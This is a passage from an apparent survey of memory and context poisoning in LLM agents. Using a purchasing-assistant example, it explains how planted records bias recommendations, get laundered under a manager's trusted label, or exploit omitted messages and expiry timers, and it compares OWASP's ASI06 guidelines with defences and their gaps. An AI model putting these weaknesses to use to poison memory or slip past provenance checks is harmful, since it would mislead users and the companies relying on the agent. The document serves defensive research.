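Outside checks also refuse some true information, and withdrawing records removes some too. Xia's outside check refused about a fifth of the safe requests, all of them close to the limit. In Lin and colleagues' LinEra tests, deleting 1% of the conversation cut the agent's score on later questions from 27.8 to 13.8 when its notes summarised whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when each note covered four turns. A company that expects to withdraw records should have each note cover only a small part of a conversation.

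### Biased answers and missing messages

Suppose the manager asks which supplier is most reliable, and the assistant recommends the adversary's firm because of a planted record. The assistant takes no action, so the gate never runs. When the manager then places the order, the gate checks a genuine instruction from someone entitled to give it. The hidden prompts that Microsoft found were written to bias recommendations, yet Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM. Showing where a recommendation came from helps only if the manager reads the label and knows how to interpret it.

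A biased answer may also be stored again under a more trusted label. Lin and colleagues describe simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, with no attacker, in which agents repeated or presupposed facts about a user and the user's replies reinforced the stored profile. If the manager answers "yes, use them again", the adversary's claim is stored under the manager's own label, and every copy keeps that label.

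Omission is also difficult to defend against, because screens, signatures, labels and root counts can only check records that exist. The design by Fei and colleagues detects a gap in the user's own messages, but the company cannot keep a complete list of what every supplier meant to send. Giving approvals an expiry date would limit how long a lost cancellation can do harm.

### How public guidance compares

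In its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP (2025) lists memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, quotes the entry's nine guidelines and applies them to a small health-data assistant. They line up with the eight defences as follows:

| Guideline, shortened | Nearest defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt data and restrict access | Protection of the store against C6 | False content that arrives by a permitted route |
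| Scan new memories and model outputs | Content screening | Plausible false statements |
| Separate users and subject areas | Labels that name the writer | False records within one user's store |
| Accept only authenticated, curated sources, and keep data no longer than necessary | Signatures and origin labels | A trusted source that an intruder controls |
| Record sources and look for suspicious updates | Origin labels | Correct labels on false statements |
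| Do not automatically feed the agent's own output back into trusted memory | Inherited labels | Summaries that the assistant needs |
| Test with attacks, keep snapshots, and have people review risky actions | Outside checks and withdrawal | What the reviewer should compare the claim with |
| Let unverified memory expire | Withdrawal, on a timer | Attacks that work before the deadline |
| Require two factors, such as a provenance score and a human's verification, before using high-impact memory | Labels with confirmation | Whether both factors rest on the same email |

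OWASP's list covers C1 and C4 well. None of the quoted guidelines addresses whether two sources derive from the same original, whether the agent's memory of its own work matches a log, or how much an agent may spend before someone confirms a new fact.

Developers can also follow the guidelines in ways that weaken other defences. Velida's assistant stores its own summaries and the names of the tools it used, but not what the tools returned. Velida counts this as protection against poisoning. The risk is small for this assistant because its tools read the owner's health data. A purchasing assistant built the same way would keep the laundered note and discard the invoice that could expose it.

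Expiry can also discard a true record while keeping a false one. Velida suggests multiplying a message's trust score by e^(−0.01d), where d is its age in days, and ignoring unverified messages that fall below 0.5. A message that starts at 1 reaches 0.5 after about 69 days. The system would therefore start to ignore the supplier's true account number, stored on 1 March, around 9 May, while a false number that arrived on 8 May would still have nearly full trust.

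The surveys put more weight on recovery. Lin and colleagues set five requirements: the system must authorise every write, trace every record to its origin, show records only to those entitled to see them, be able to restore an earlier state, and limit what remains exposed after a deletion. Restoring an earlier state must not bring back anything the company has since deleted, a condition that matters if the March snapshot contains the false number. They also require that the memory stay useful:

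U ≥ u_min > U₀

U is the agent's performance on legitimate tasks that need memory, u_min is a minimum fixed before the test, and U₀ is the agent's performance with memory switched off. A store that refuses everything would therefore fail. But an assistant could meet all these conditions and still pay an intruder who writes from the supplier's mailbox. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that using a stored value also requires checking its factual basis and whether the action is permitted.

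Ding and colleagues name five properties that stored state should keep as it changes. They concern authority, scope, deletion, provenance and rollback, so they overlap heavily with inherited labels and withdrawal. None concerns the independence of evidence.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, come closest to a table of threats and defences. They argue that single-point defences rarely combine well, and they match seven kinds of attacker with suitable measures. Against insiders, they list separation of duties, approval workflows and audit logs, which would help the company against C4 and parts of C6. Against an attacker who controls outside content, such as a web page or an email, they suggest measures that include provenance labels and lists of approved sources. They do not treat an attacker who has taken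 over an approved source as a separate case, although a list that approves the supplier's mailbox would also admit an intruder who is using it.
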